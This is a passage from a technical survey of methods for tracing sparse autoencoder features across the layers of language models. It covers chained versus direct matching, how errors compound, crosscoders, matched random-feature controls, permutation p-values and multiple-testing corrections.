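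Another option is to accept only mutual best matches, where each feature is the other's top choice. This also pairs A with X and leaves B unmatched. But a mutual match can still be a poor one. If all the scores between two dictionaries of 16,384 features were independent random numbers, any given pair would be mutual with probability $1/(2\times 16{,}384-1)$, and about half of all features would have a mutual best match. Requiring ten mutual links in a row is much stricter, since only about 16 of the 16,384 features would pass by chance. These figures are only a guide because real scores aren't independent. The rule also still needs a minimum score.

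Mutual matching also removes splits and merges, because it allows each feature at most one partner in the other layer. To keep them, a researcher can record every pair above the cutoff and draw the lineage as a branching graph. Suppose the layer-5 panic feature fires 1,000 times, and two layer-6 features fire on 300 and 700 of those tokens and nowhere else. Each later feature has a necessity of 1, and their sufficiencies of 0.3 and 0.7 add up to 1, as they would in a clean split. In a clean merge, each earlier feature has a sufficiency of 1 and the necessities add up to 1. The narrow features may already exist at the earlier layer, so it's worth searching for them there before calling the pattern a split.

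Sometimes a feature seems to disappear for one layer and return at the next, perhaps because one SAE failed to learn it. Allowing a chain to skip a layer would bridge such gaps, but it would also make false chains more likely to continue, so any control chains must be built under the same rule.

### How errors build up

If each link is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $n$ links is entirely right with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.9$, a ten-link chain is entirely right with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so about two chains in three contain at least one mistake. Over the 25 links between the first and last layers of Gemma 2 2B, the probability that the whole chain is right falls to 7%. For a ten-link chain to be entirely right 90% of the time, each link would have to be right about 99% of the time.

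The links in a real chain are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of the features are easy and always matched correctly, while the other half are matched correctly 80% of the time at each link. The average accuracy is still 0.9, but 55% of ten-link chains are now entirely correct, and nearly all of those follow easy features. Reporting accuracy separately for common and rare features, or for single-word and broader ones, would therefore be more informative than one average.

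After a wrong link, a chain can follow a different feature and still have excellent scores at every later step, so the average score doesn't reveal the error. It helps to report the score of the weakest link and the gap between the best and second-best candidates at each step. Cao and colleagues suggest using that gap to flag unstable matches.

The last feature in a chain can differ greatly from the first even if every link is correct. Suppose the decoder cosine at each step is 0.9, a turn of about 26 degrees. If the turns are unrelated, the cosine between the first and last directions after ten steps is about $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. If the turns all go the same way, the direction is more than 90 degrees from the first by the fourth step.

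The same geometry applies to Pearson correlation, which is the cosine between two lists of activations after subtracting their means. The five links in the real GPT-2 small panic lineage, from layer 0 to layer 5, all have correlations of at least 0.96. This guarantees only that the correlation between the two ends is at least 0.15. The actual value is probably much higher, since it would be about 0.82 if the changes at each link were unrelated. Computing it directly takes one more pass over the same data.

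Features that survive in long chains may also be unusual. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, 43% of the Pythia-160M features whose firing was most widely spread after 1,000 training steps survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those whose firing was least spread. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* used decoder directions to follow features from layer 0 of a single-cell model. Only 1.8% persisted for four to ten layers, and none lasted beyond layer 11. Of these longer-lived features, 3.7% had a biological annotation, compared with 59.6% of the short-lived ones. Findings about long lineages may therefore not hold for features in general.

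### Chaining or matching directly

Matching the first and last layers directly avoids the errors that accumulate along a chain, but the two layers may be too different to compare. Laptev and colleagues chose a chain because they expected the meanings of features to change substantially between distant layers.

Balagansky and colleagues tried both direct and chained matching in the Gemma 2 experiment described earlier, which started from layers 10, 12 and 20. With direct matching, the average similarity rating held up for about five layers, though individual features could last for much longer or shorter stretches. Chained matches did adequately over short distances, especially in the later layers, but diverged from the direct matches over longer ones.

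Matching was poor before layer 10, perhaps partly because the sparsity of the early SAEs is uneven. The average number of active features per token falls from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rises to 125 at layer 4. Under one-to-one matching, on average at least 82 of the 141 features active at layer 2 must have an inactive partner at layer 3, even if every match is correct. Any chain from layer 2 to layer 4 therefore passes through a layer with far fewer active features.

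Balagansky and colleagues also varied the number of active features in the SAEs for layers 20 and 21. The matches explained the most variance at around 70 active features per token. The researchers suggest that too few features leave out information, while more than 100 add noisy ones that are hard to match. Using early SAEs with more even counts of active features also improved explained variance. But the description ratings came from the original, uneven SAEs, so it is unclear whether evening out the counts would fix the poor ratings or whether early features really change faster.

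Cao and colleagues compared chained and direct matching for both decoder cosine and SAE Match. The table shows the percentage of matches whose captions a language model judged similar:

| Model and layers | Links in chain | Cosine, direct | Cosine, chained | SAE Match, direct | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 6 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 11 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
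| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 13 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 25 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

Direct matching did clearly better than chaining in GPT-2 between layers 5 and 11. Cosine matches between layers 5 and 6 were similar 66.2% of the time, so compounding over six links would give $0.662^6$, or 8.4%, close to the 7.8% observed for the chain. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes that every later link is as reliable as the first. The same calculation predicts about 1% over eleven links, well below the observed 5.4%. Some unrelated features probably have similar captions by chance, but the comparison included no random pairs to show how many.

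The Gemma results are less clear. With SAE Match, chaining did better than direct matching between layers 12 and 25, but all the scores are low. Because these SAEs are trained on MLP outputs, there is also less reason to expect an unbroken chain than there would be with residual stream SAEs.

A chain can score low even when its links are correct. If a panic feature gradually becomes a feature for economic policy, a correct chain will connect two features with different captions. Direct matching selects the feature at the far layer that is most similar to the original, while chaining tries to follow the original as it changes from layer to layer. If both methods lead to the same feature, that agreement supports the connection. If they lead to different features, comparing the direct match with the feature at each step of the chain can show where the two results diverge.

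### When the three measures disagree

A chain is easier to check if each link comes with all three scores. In this table, "high" and "low" mean relative to the scores of comparable random features at the same pair of layers:

| Decoder cosine | Activation correlation | Top-context overlap | Likely meaning | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | A good candidate for a link | Compare with control chains, then try ablation |
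| Low | High | High | The direction changed, or both features respond to a common trigger | Correlate activations among occurrences of a single word |
| High | Low | Low | The later encoder is silent or selective, or both directions contain a common component | Check the later feature's score before its threshold, and recompute cosine without the mean decoder direction |
| High | High | Low | The features fire together, but small differences in strength change the rankings | Compare firings sampled across all strengths |
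| High | Low | High | One feature may be a narrower version of the other | Compute necessity and sufficiency, and look for both versions at both layers |
| Low | High | Low | A few extreme activations may dominate the correlation | Recompute it without those tokens |
| Low | Low | High | The features agree only at their strongest, or fire on different words in the same passages | Sample weaker firings, and compare contexts token by token |
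| Low | Low | Low | There is no link, or the features are too rare to judge | Check the number of joint firings, then record no match |

Two features can have highly correlated activations but low cosine similarity without either measure being wrong. *Features have life history. And we should care* found this pattern over training in about 50 long-lived features in each of two Pythia models. After 1,000 steps, the features' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final ones, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to the final directions. Putting the early decoder directions into the final SAEs of Pythia-160M raised prediction loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features (0.90). Features that fire on the same text are therefore not always interchangeable, and researchers who report a lineage should state whether they claim that firing,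 direction or both persist.

### Training one dictionary for several layers

Lawson and colleagues avoid the need for matching by training a single SAE, called a multi-layer SAE, on the residual stream at all layers, so each feature has the same index at every layer. Each layer's vector is a separate training example, so a feature keeps the same encoder and decoder directions throughout but can have a different activation at each layer. On the first five layers of Pythia-70m, the shared SAE left 6.9–13.7% of the variance unexplained, only slightly more than the 6.7–13.6% for SAEs trained on each layer alone.

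The researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on for the same token. To test this, they measured the spread of each feature's activation over layers as the variance of the layer number, which is zero for a feature active at only one layer. In eight models, the average variance for a single feature over 10 million tokens was 54–88% of the variance for all features combined, so most features were active at several layers across the corpus. For a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the single-feature variance, and many features were active at just one layer.

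A panic feature could produce this pattern by firing at layer 3 in one passage and at layer 8 in another. The variance of the layer at which it fires is 6.25 over both passages, but zero for each token. The feature has the same index at both layers, but its activation does not continue from layer 3 to layer 8 in either passage.

The low single-token figure doesn't rule out lineages over a few layers. In a 24-layer model whose activity is spread evenly, the total variance in layer position is about 48. If single features have 80% of that variance and single tokens have 5% of the single-feature figure, the single-token variance is 1.9. A feature equally active at five adjacent layers would have a variance of 2. The average could also come from a few features that persist across many layers and many that don't persist at all, so a distribution of run lengths would be better evidence.

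Lawson and colleagues also counted the layers at which each feature fired on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens. The average was at most about a fifth of each model's layers, but it depends heavily on the threshold. In Pythia-70m, the SAE has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active per token at each layer. An average feature therefore fires about 9,800 times per layer, just below the threshold.

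The shared SAE could have learned a separate copy of the same feature for each layer. Lawson and colleagues looked for copies by comparing the cosines between the dictionary's decoder vectors with those between random vectors and those between vectors they had duplicated with added noise. They found few near-copies. But if a feature's direction changes between layers, its copies could have low cosines, and this check would miss them. Translating each layer's activations towards the final layer's coordinates increased the spread for single tokens, but the overall results changed little.

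The crosscoders described earlier allow for changing directions. They compute

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

Since $f$ has no layer index, a crosscoder feature cannot be on at layer 5 and off at layer 6 for the same token. Its presence at a layer depends on the length of its decoder vector there, which is the same for every token. In the 18-layer model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, most features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually, and many had substantial decoder vectors at most or all layers.

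*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small router to pick one layer for each input, and a shared SAE encodes only that layer's activation. This needs far fewer parameters than a crosscoder, but it can't show whether a feature persists across layers, because the SAE never encodes two layers for the same input.

### What a shared dictionary assumes

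*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes crosscoders as a way to understand how features propagate through the residual stream. Crosscoders find structure shared across layers. With the same total number of features, Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder had a much lower loss than separate SAEs, although it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss. But a lineage is supposed to test whether features at different layers are the same, and a crosscoder assumes part of the answer by using one dictionary for all the layers.

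A multi-layer SAE defines "the same feature" as the same direction. If a layer rewrites the panic signal in a new direction, the SAE has to give it a new feature number, and the lineage appears to end. A crosscoder instead defines "the same feature" as firing on the same tokens. Suppose a panic feature at layer 5 and a separately computed crisis feature at layer 6 always fire together with equal strength. Lindsey and colleagues' sparsity penalty multiplies a feature's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors, so combining the two costs

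$$f\bigl(\lVert d_5\rVert + \lVert d_6\rVert\bigr) = f\lVert d_5\rVert + f\lVert d_6\rVert ,$$

which is exactly what keeping them separate would cost. Combining them also frees a place in the dictionary. Training therefore favours a single feature, even if no information passed from one layer's signal to the other's.

Crosscoders can also make shared features look separate. *ChronoLens* (2026), which compares language use under different conditions rather than at different layers, warns that a sparsity penalty can shrink a shared feature unevenly and make it look specific to one condition. Its control is a null crosscoder trained on the same data, with the same dictionary size and training procedure. For layers, a suitable null would pair layer-5 activations from one passage with layer-6 activations from another. Any features that still spanned both layers would show how much apparent continuity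 the method creates by itself.

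## Matched random-feature controls

A best-match search always returns a match, even when there is no real link between the features, so a researcher has to know how high the best score tends to be in that case.

### The best cosine among random directions

For decoder cosine, a simple version of this chance level comes from the cosine $c$ between a fixed direction in $d$ dimensions and a random one. The average of $c$ is zero. A random unit vector's squared cosines with the $d$ coordinate axes add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the standard deviation of $c$ is $1/\sqrt d$. In high dimensions $c$ is nearly normal, and the probability that it exceeds $t$ is below about $e^{-dt^2/2}$.

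Among $m$ independent random directions, the expected number with a cosine above $t$ is then at most about $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$. The best cosine should lie near the value of $t$ at which this number drops to 1:

$$m\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}} .$$

For a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, with 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, this gives 0.092. For GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, it gives 0.162. Both values are slightly too high, because the exponential overestimates the tail of the normal distribution. The average best cosine is closer to 0.083 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.147 for GPT-2 small.

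Dictionary size has little effect because the level depends only on its logarithm. A million features would raise the Gemma figure only to 0.11. Choosing the closest of all $m^2$ pairs between two layers, which is 268 million pairs for Gemma, multiplies the level by $\sqrt 2$, giving 0.13 for Gemma and 0.23 for GPT-2 small. All these values are below the loosest residual-stream cutoff mentioned so far, the 0.3 that Cho and colleagues used.

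### Why real dictionaries score higher by chance

Real decoder directions don't spread evenly over the space, and unevenness raises the best cosine between unrelated features. If the directions average to zero and have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the cosine between two unrelated ones has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} .$$

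This effective dimension equals $d$ when every dimension has the same variance and is smaller otherwise. If it is 300 for a Gemma dictionary, the best match among 16,384 unrelated directions has a cosine of about 0.25 instead of 0.09. If most features also share a common component with weight $\alpha = 0.5$, this cosine rises to about $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.44$, by the formula given earlier.

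Low cutoffs are the most vulnerable to chance matches. Laptev and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.15 for matches in the MLP and attention SAEs when they built flow graphs for steering. Matches that good would almost never occur by chance in 2,304 evenly used dimensions, but they would occur routinely with an effective dimension of about 860.

Real directions also cluster by meaning. The panic feature at layer 5 is probably close to the features for "alarm" and "dread". Even if layer 6 had no panic feature, the search could return its alarm feature with a fairly high cosine. No formula based on the overall spread of the directions accounts for that.

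### Nulls that keep more of the structure

A good null removes the link under test and preserves as much else as possible. For directions, one improvement is to draw random vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) did this in a different kind of experiment, which measured how sensitive GPT-2 is to moving its activations in various directions. Earlier work had used evenly spread random directions as the baseline. The paper had two new baselines. One was the difference between two random vectors with the activations' covariance, and the other was a mixture of real activations sampled from 2 million tokens.

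The same construction works for matching. A researcher searches the real layer-6 dictionary for the closest match to each random direction and records the cosine. However, this null does not reproduce a component that all decoder directions share, because taking a difference cancels the mean activation. Random vectors with the mean and covariance of the decoder columns would reproduce it.

Similarity measures that compare when features fire need a control that changes how the two layers' activations line up across tokens. The usual control shifts the layer-6 activations along the token sequence relative to the layer-5 activations, wrapping any that pass the end back to the beginning. This preserves each feature's firing rate, range of activation strengths and tendency to fire in bursts, as well as the correlations among layer-6 features. It removes only the token-by-token agreement between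 layers. The shift should be longer than a typical document, because otherwise two features for the same topic will still overlap.

The length of the shift also determines whether the null controls for position. Suppose the text consists of 128-token passages. A shift by a multiple of 128 aligns the first token of one passage with the first token of another, so features that fire only at the start of a passage still correlate almost perfectly under the null, which shows that position can explain their real correlation. With any other shift, their correlation under the null drops sharply, which makes the real correlation seem like stronger evidence of a match than it is.

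Shifting also shows how high the best correlation can get by chance when features are rare. If an earlier feature fires on three of 30,000 tokens, and 32,768 later features each fire on three random tokens, the chance that a given later feature overlaps with the earlier one on one token is about 0.0003, so around ten of them will. Each of those has an on/off correlation of about 0.33 with the earlier feature, and the search will return one of them. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens and dictionaries of this size when they matched features between Pythia models, although their requirement that paired features share a keyword would remove many of these chance matches.

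Random directions and shifted activations do not control for correlation that arises because two features respond to the same word. To control for this, a researcher can shuffle the complete layer-6 activations among occurrences of the same word, so that one "panic" receives the activations of another. This preserves each feature's average response to each word. Any correlation above this null must therefore come from similar responses to context, the within-word part of the covariance described earlier.

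| Null | What it preserves | What a score above it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread random directions | The number of candidates and dimensions | The luck of the search in an evenly filled space | Uneven directions |
| Random directions with the activations' covariance | The dimensions that activations favour | A match due to broad crowding | Local clusters of related features |
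| Activations shifted along the token sequence | Firing rates, strengths and bursts | Coincidental joint firing | A common trigger word |
| Activations exchanged within a word | Average responses to each word | A common trigger word as the whole explanation | The same context computed separately at each layer |
| Real features from the same layer | All the structure of a trained dictionary | The explanation that most such features score as well | Real links among the controls |

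### Real features as controls

The control in the last row of the table, which sends a random layer-5 feature through the search, shows how a typical feature scores. The result is not strictly a null distribution, because the random feature may have a real successor of its own. Suppose 80% of layer-5 features continue into layer 6 with correlations around 0.9. A panic link of 0.9 would then fall in the middle of the controls, which would show that the panic feature is typical in this respect but would not be evidence against the link.

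Real-feature controls suit comparative claims, such as that emotion features persist across more layers than others. Shifted and exchanged activations test whether a link exists at all. A researcher who presents one remarkable lineage usually needs both kinds of control.

A control can also keep the starting feature, 4102, and compare its match, 11730, with other layer-6 features of similar firing rate. The search selected 11730 because it had the highest similarity to 4102, so it necessarily scores higher than the others on the same text and measure. The comparison is informative only on new text or with a measure that wasn't used in the search.

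*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) comes closest to a fully matched control for SAE features, though it concerns single layers. It tests whether a feature that tends to fire before a particular token helps the model predict that token. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and selected the 150 features in each layer most strongly associated with a next token. They matched each selected feature with three controls from the same layer that had a similar firing rate and activation size but a different associated token.

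The researchers then removed each feature's contribution and checked whether predictions of the selected feature's token worsened more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the selected features and 0.5% of the controls. Because the controls were about as active as the selected features, general disruption can't explain the gap.

The same study shows that beating an easy null can mean little. Its screening test required a feature's associated token to be more than four times as common when the feature fired as it is in general. The test rejected all 16 artificial features, which were random directions, scrambled features, noisy copies and nearly dead features. But more than half of the real features that passed the screening test failed the removal test.

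Some of those failures may come from flaws in the removal test. The researchers checked the test on positive controls, which were directions computed to affect the token in question. It detected 90% of them in the two Pythia-160M layers. In the Pythia-410M layers, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so the test remained unvalidated there. A lineage study can create a positive control by adding a noisy copy of a layer-5 feature's activations to the layer-6 data as an extra candidate, then measuring how much noise it takes before the search stops finding the copy.

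### What to match on

Firing rate is the first property to match, because it determines the chance level of Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency and how stable every estimate is. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* sorts features into four groups by a property called dominance and compares one group with the other three, matching them on firing rate. It ranks the features of each SAE by firing rate and pairs each feature in that group with the nearest unused feature from the others, provided that their ranks differ by no more than a set tolerance, called a caliper.

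| Largest allowed difference in rank | Pairs kept | Remaining difference in firing rate | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | | 0.715 | −1.59 |
| 20 percentile points | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 |
| 10 percentile points | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 |
| 5 percentile points | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 |

The third column shows the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. A common rule of thumb is to accept values below 0.1. The strictest caliper nearly removes the imbalance but discards 45% of the features, so its result applies only to the rest. Matching made the effect larger here, so controls do not always shrink an effect. The researchers note that the groups could still differ in the kind of feature they contain.

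A few strong activations can dominate a Pearson correlation, and two features with the same firing rate can have very different activation ranges. It therefore helps to match random controls on a feature's average activation when it is active and on the ratio of its maximum activation to that average.

Controls should also match the feature's trigger. Features tied to a single word persist better across layers than broader ones, so a single-word feature needs single-word controls, preferably for words about as common as its own. Controls for a broader feature should fire on a similar range of text. If the panic feature fires mainly in news reports, features that fire mainly in source code are poor controls for it.

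Random directions don't capture how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures this crowding by neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The paper uses it to predict how well features work for steering. In a lineage study, a control with the same neighbour density as the panic feature is about as likely to be matched to a close but wrong feature at the next layer.

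Matching on several properties at once quickly reduces the number of available controls. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and the studied feature ranks near the middle on firing rate, activation size and crowding. If the three properties are independent, a caliper of 5 percentile points on either side for each property leaves $16{,}384 \times 0.1^3 \approx 16$ controls. With 16 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or about 0.06. Calipers of 20 points leave about 1,050 controls, but match them less closely. Researchers should report the remaining imbalance whichever caliper they choose.

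Reweighting avoids discarding features. If a band of firing rates holds 30% of the studied features but only 10% of the controls, each control in that band counts three times. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a similar weighting by frequency to compare Gemma Scope dictionaries of different widths. Its main finding, that features in wider dictionaries are less sensitive on average, still held after the weighting.

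An unmatched control can greatly exaggerate an effect. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on recordings of brain activity. The researchers filtered the alpha rhythm out of the recordings and measured how much the firing of SAE features changed, compared with a sham filter. The alpha filter had 7.33 times the effect of the sham on average, and a larger effect in all 27 configurations. When the two filters were matched for how much they distorted the signal, the ratio fell to 1.42, and the alpha filter had the larger effect in only 19 of the 27 configurations.

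### What not to match on

Matching controls on a consequence of the link removes the effect that the comparison is meant to test. If every control must also have a layer-6 partner with a correlation above 0.9, the controls will score as high as the panic feature whether or not its link is real. Matching on the number of layers a feature survives, or on its similarity to the later dictionary, causes the same problem. Crowding should be measured in the feature's own layer, because its average cosine with the 50 nearest directions at layer 6 would include the true successor and any near-copies of it.

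It is less clear whether controls should match the original feature's trigger word. Another layer-5 feature that fires on "panic" is a strict control, but it may lead to the same layer-6 feature. Its high score would then count against the original link, even though both links are real. One solution is to report two comparisons, one with controls that fire on the same word and one with controls that fire on equally common words.

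The brain-activity study shows how much the choice can matter. Besides matching the filters, the study rescaled the original responses afterwards. Dividing by signal distortion gave a ratio of 1.32 in favour of alpha, but dividing by the spectral energy that each filter removed gave 0.28, which reversed the result in all 27 configurations. A researcher has to decide in advance, and for reasons other than the result, which of these quantities is a nuisance and which is part of the effect.

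### A dictionary that matched only the average

Matching an average does not guarantee that the rest of the distribution matches. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE features to find equivalent items in different formal systems, such as the same theorem in two proof assistants. To check that the learned features mattered, they replaced the encoder with a random one that had the same width (131,072 features) and a single threshold for all features. They set the threshold so that an average of 122.6 features were active per token, close to the real SAE's 127.8.

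The averages agreed, but the median token in the random version activated only 50 features, and 11% of the features never fired on the calibration sample. Yang and colleagues attribute this to using one threshold for all features when activations cluster around certain directions. A random feature that lies along one of these directions scores high on many tokens, while one pointing away from it may never reach the threshold. The real SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

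The comparison of theorems probably holds despite the mismatch, because the gaps between real and random features were large. In one task, matching statements between the proof assistants Lean 4 and HOL Light, the real features scored 0.898 and the random ones 0.349. In a lineage study, though, such a dictionary would distort the controls in both directions. Silent features can never be selected as the best match in a search based on firing, which lowers the chance level. Later-layer candidates that fire on a large share of tokens raise the chance level for Jaccard and sufficiency.

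A researcher can fix this by giving each random feature its own threshold. If real feature $i$ fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the threshold for random feature $i$ is the value that its score exceeds on the same fraction of tokens. The two dictionaries then have the same distribution of firing rates, and therefore the same average number of active features per token. The number active on any given token can still differ, so it needs a separate check.

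### Sending controls through the whole procedure

Researchers build a recurring lineage by picking a starting feature, searching thousands of candidates at each layer, linking the highest-scoring ones and applying cutoffs. Each step favours high scores, so a control has to go through all of them. Comparing a finished lineage with random pairs of features is unfair because only the lineage was selected for high scores.

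The choice of starting feature is the easiest step to forget when matching a control. Suppose 1% of random features produce a chain that passes all the cutoffs. A researcher who tries 500 features and writes about the best one will find such a chain with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, even if those features are no better than random. For a fair comparison, the researcher would draw 500 random features, keep the best chain, and repeat this many times.

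The controls also need the same cutoffs as the real feature. If the researcher lowered a cutoff from 0.7 to 0.6 because the panic lineage broke at layer 9, every control should be traced with the 0.6 cutoff too. If the rules let a chain skip a layer, or let the researcher reject a partner with an implausible description, the same rules should apply to the controls. Human judgements are hard to repeat a thousand times, so it is better to keep them out of the procedure or to have a judge rate real and control links without knowing which are which.

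The score must also depend on the links. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example where this condition failed, in tests of maps between the activations of two models. One criterion for accepting a map was linear CKA, a standard measure of similarity between two sets of activations. Adding a random rotation to a map destroyed the correspondence but left the CKA unchanged, because CKA does not depend on the map. Under a rule that accepted a map if it met either the CKA or the reconstruction criterion, 12 of 20 null tests on Pythia models passed.

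### An invented example with 999 control chains

Suppose a researcher chooses the layer-5 panic feature for its meaning, before looking at any other layer, and wants to follow it to layer 11. The researcher splits the corpus by document into text A and text B. At each layer, the researcher uses text A to find the feature in the next layer with the highest activation correlation, and ends the chain if that correlation is below 0.5. The researcher then recomputes the correlations for these same matches on text B. The test statistic is the lowest of the six correlations on text B. The researcher chose this statistic in advance because one bad match breaks the chain.

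On text B, the links score 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.86, so the statistic, the weakest link, is 0.79. The researcher then draws 999 layer-5 features that match the panic feature within 20 percentile points on firing rate, activation size and crowding, and runs the same procedure on each. 359 of the resulting chains end before layer 11 and score zero. Of the other 640, 11 have a weakest link of at least 0.79.

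With $b$ controls at or above the observed score out of $n$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1} = \frac{11+1}{999+1} = 0.012 .$$

The added 1s count the panic chain itself. If the panic feature is no different from its controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of ranking in the top 12 is 12/1,000. The formula also keeps the p-value above zero, since 999 controls are too few to justify a p-value below 0.001. Because the researcher sampled the controls, the p-value of 0.012 is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.006 to 0.02.

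The 359 failed chains belong in the count because the panic feature's chain could have failed too. If the researcher had picked the feature because its chain reached layer 11, the fair comparison would be with the 640 controls whose chains also reached it, and the p-value would be 12/641, or 0.019.

This result means that few comparable features produce a chain this strong. To test whether the chain reflects any agreement between layers, the researcher would keep the panic feature, replace the 999 control features with 999 shifted or exchanged versions of the activations, and repeat the search on each. The formula for $p$ stays the same.

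The separate text matters because the highest score in a search is partly due to luck. In the earlier example, where features fire three times in 30,000 tokens, a best correlation of 0.33 on text A would usually drop to about zero on text B. Splitting by document keeps copies and continuations of the same passage from appearing in both texts, but any split leaves fewer examples of rare features in each part. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train the SAEs, 20% to interpret features and 20% to test them. Of its 600 selected features, 191 were excluded because their token was too rare in the test portion.

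Decoder cosine uses no text, so it cannot be recomputed on text B. A researcher can instead propose links by cosine and test them by correlation on text B, as long as the control chains also come from a cosine search.

Lan and colleagues' results show the limits of using few random controls. They compared groups of matched features from two models using SVCCA, which measures how well two sets of directions line up after linear transformations, and built a null distribution by shuffling the pairings. They report several p-values from 1,000 shuffles as 0.00, but the standard formula, which counts the real pairing along with the shuffled ones, would give at least 0.001. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they used only ten random pairings for one pair of layers. The matched features scored 0.70 and the random pairings averaged 0.009, but ten pairings can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

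Their results also show that controls must match the feature group in size, because small sets are easier to line up by chance. Shuffled pairings averaged 0.05 for 228 features related to time and 0.15 for 24 emotion features, so a chance score typical of the emotion group would be unusual for the time group.

### Testing many lineages

A p-value of 0.012 for the panic lineage is weaker evidence if it was one of 40 lineages tested. If none of the 40 had a real effect, two would still fall below 0.05 on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125, so the panic lineage is no longer significant. With 999 controls, a lineage can meet this threshold only if it scores higher than all of them. For 100 lineages the threshold is 0.0005, and reaching it requires at least 1,999 controls per lineage.

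The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It should keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted lineages to at most 5%. The researcher sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05\,k/40$, and accepts the first $k$ lineages. If the panic lineage has the tenth smallest p-value, its threshold is 0.0125, so its p-value of 0.012 passes.

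Lineages are rarely independent. Chains for "panic", "alarm" and "dread" may merge at layer 8 and share every later link, so one link that scores well by chance helps all three. The control chains can merge too, so 999 of them may end at far fewer features and provide less information than 999 independent chains would. Counting the distinct features at which they end gives a rough measure of how much they have merged. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* handled a similar dependence in its confidence interval by treating features associated with the same concept as a cluster.

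It also helps to decide what would count as failure before running any experiments. Yang and colleagues decided in advance that their claim would stand if the real features did significantly better than those from a random dictionary in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They would redescribe their contribution if the random features came within noise of the real ones in at least 8.

### What the published studies compared against

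Balagansky and colleagues' main baseline for weight error was the original feature order, which pairs feature 1 at one layer with feature 1 at the next. The numbering is nearly arbitrary, so this amounts to random pairing. Beating this baseline shows that matching has some effect, but any search for the closest feature would beat it, even among unrelated directions. They also had a language model rate their matches, but gave no ratings of random or near-miss pairs for comparison.

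The same study included a harder comparison that has received less attention. When the researchers tested whether matched features could replace a layer, they also tried passing on the previous layer's reconstruction unchanged, with no matching. In the early layers of Gemma 2, this explained more variance than the matched features, and in later layers the two were roughly equal. High explained variance in the later layers may therefore reflect how little each layer changes the residual stream, and it gives little information about individual links.

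Laptev and colleagues compared the effect of switching off the best cosine match with that of switching off a random pick from the five best. All five candidates are close neighbours of the feature being matched, and the random pick is the best match itself one time in five, so the comparison tests whether the order among near neighbours matters. It does not test a feature with the same firing rate from elsewhere in the dictionary, and it covers only single steps at layers 6, 12 and 18, not chains of steps.

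Balcells and colleagues based their 0.95 correlation cutoff for GPT-2 small on one experimenter's judgement of feature descriptions. They warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious. With many joint firings, coincidence is very unlikely to produce so high a correlation, but both features could be responding to the same trigger word, which was not tested. For their ablations, they sampled pairs from ten bands of similarity and compared strongly related pairs with weakly related ones, but they did not match the bands on firing rate or activation size.

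Droste and colleagues use a combination score that corrects for common features, and they discard combinations with too few joint firings. These steps don't show how many of their 262,735 candidate combinations would have passed if they had replaced the real MLP feature with a random one that had the same firing rate.

None of these cross-layer studies appears to have run matched random features through the complete procedure, from choosing a starting feature to applying the last cutoff. The parts exist separately. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses matching and separate test text, and Lan and colleagues use shuffled pairings. For a chain of several layers, the main obstacle is probably effort rather than compute, because once the activations for two corpora are stored, a thousand control chains require only a thousand more searches per layer.

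## Retraining, random dictionaries and untrained models

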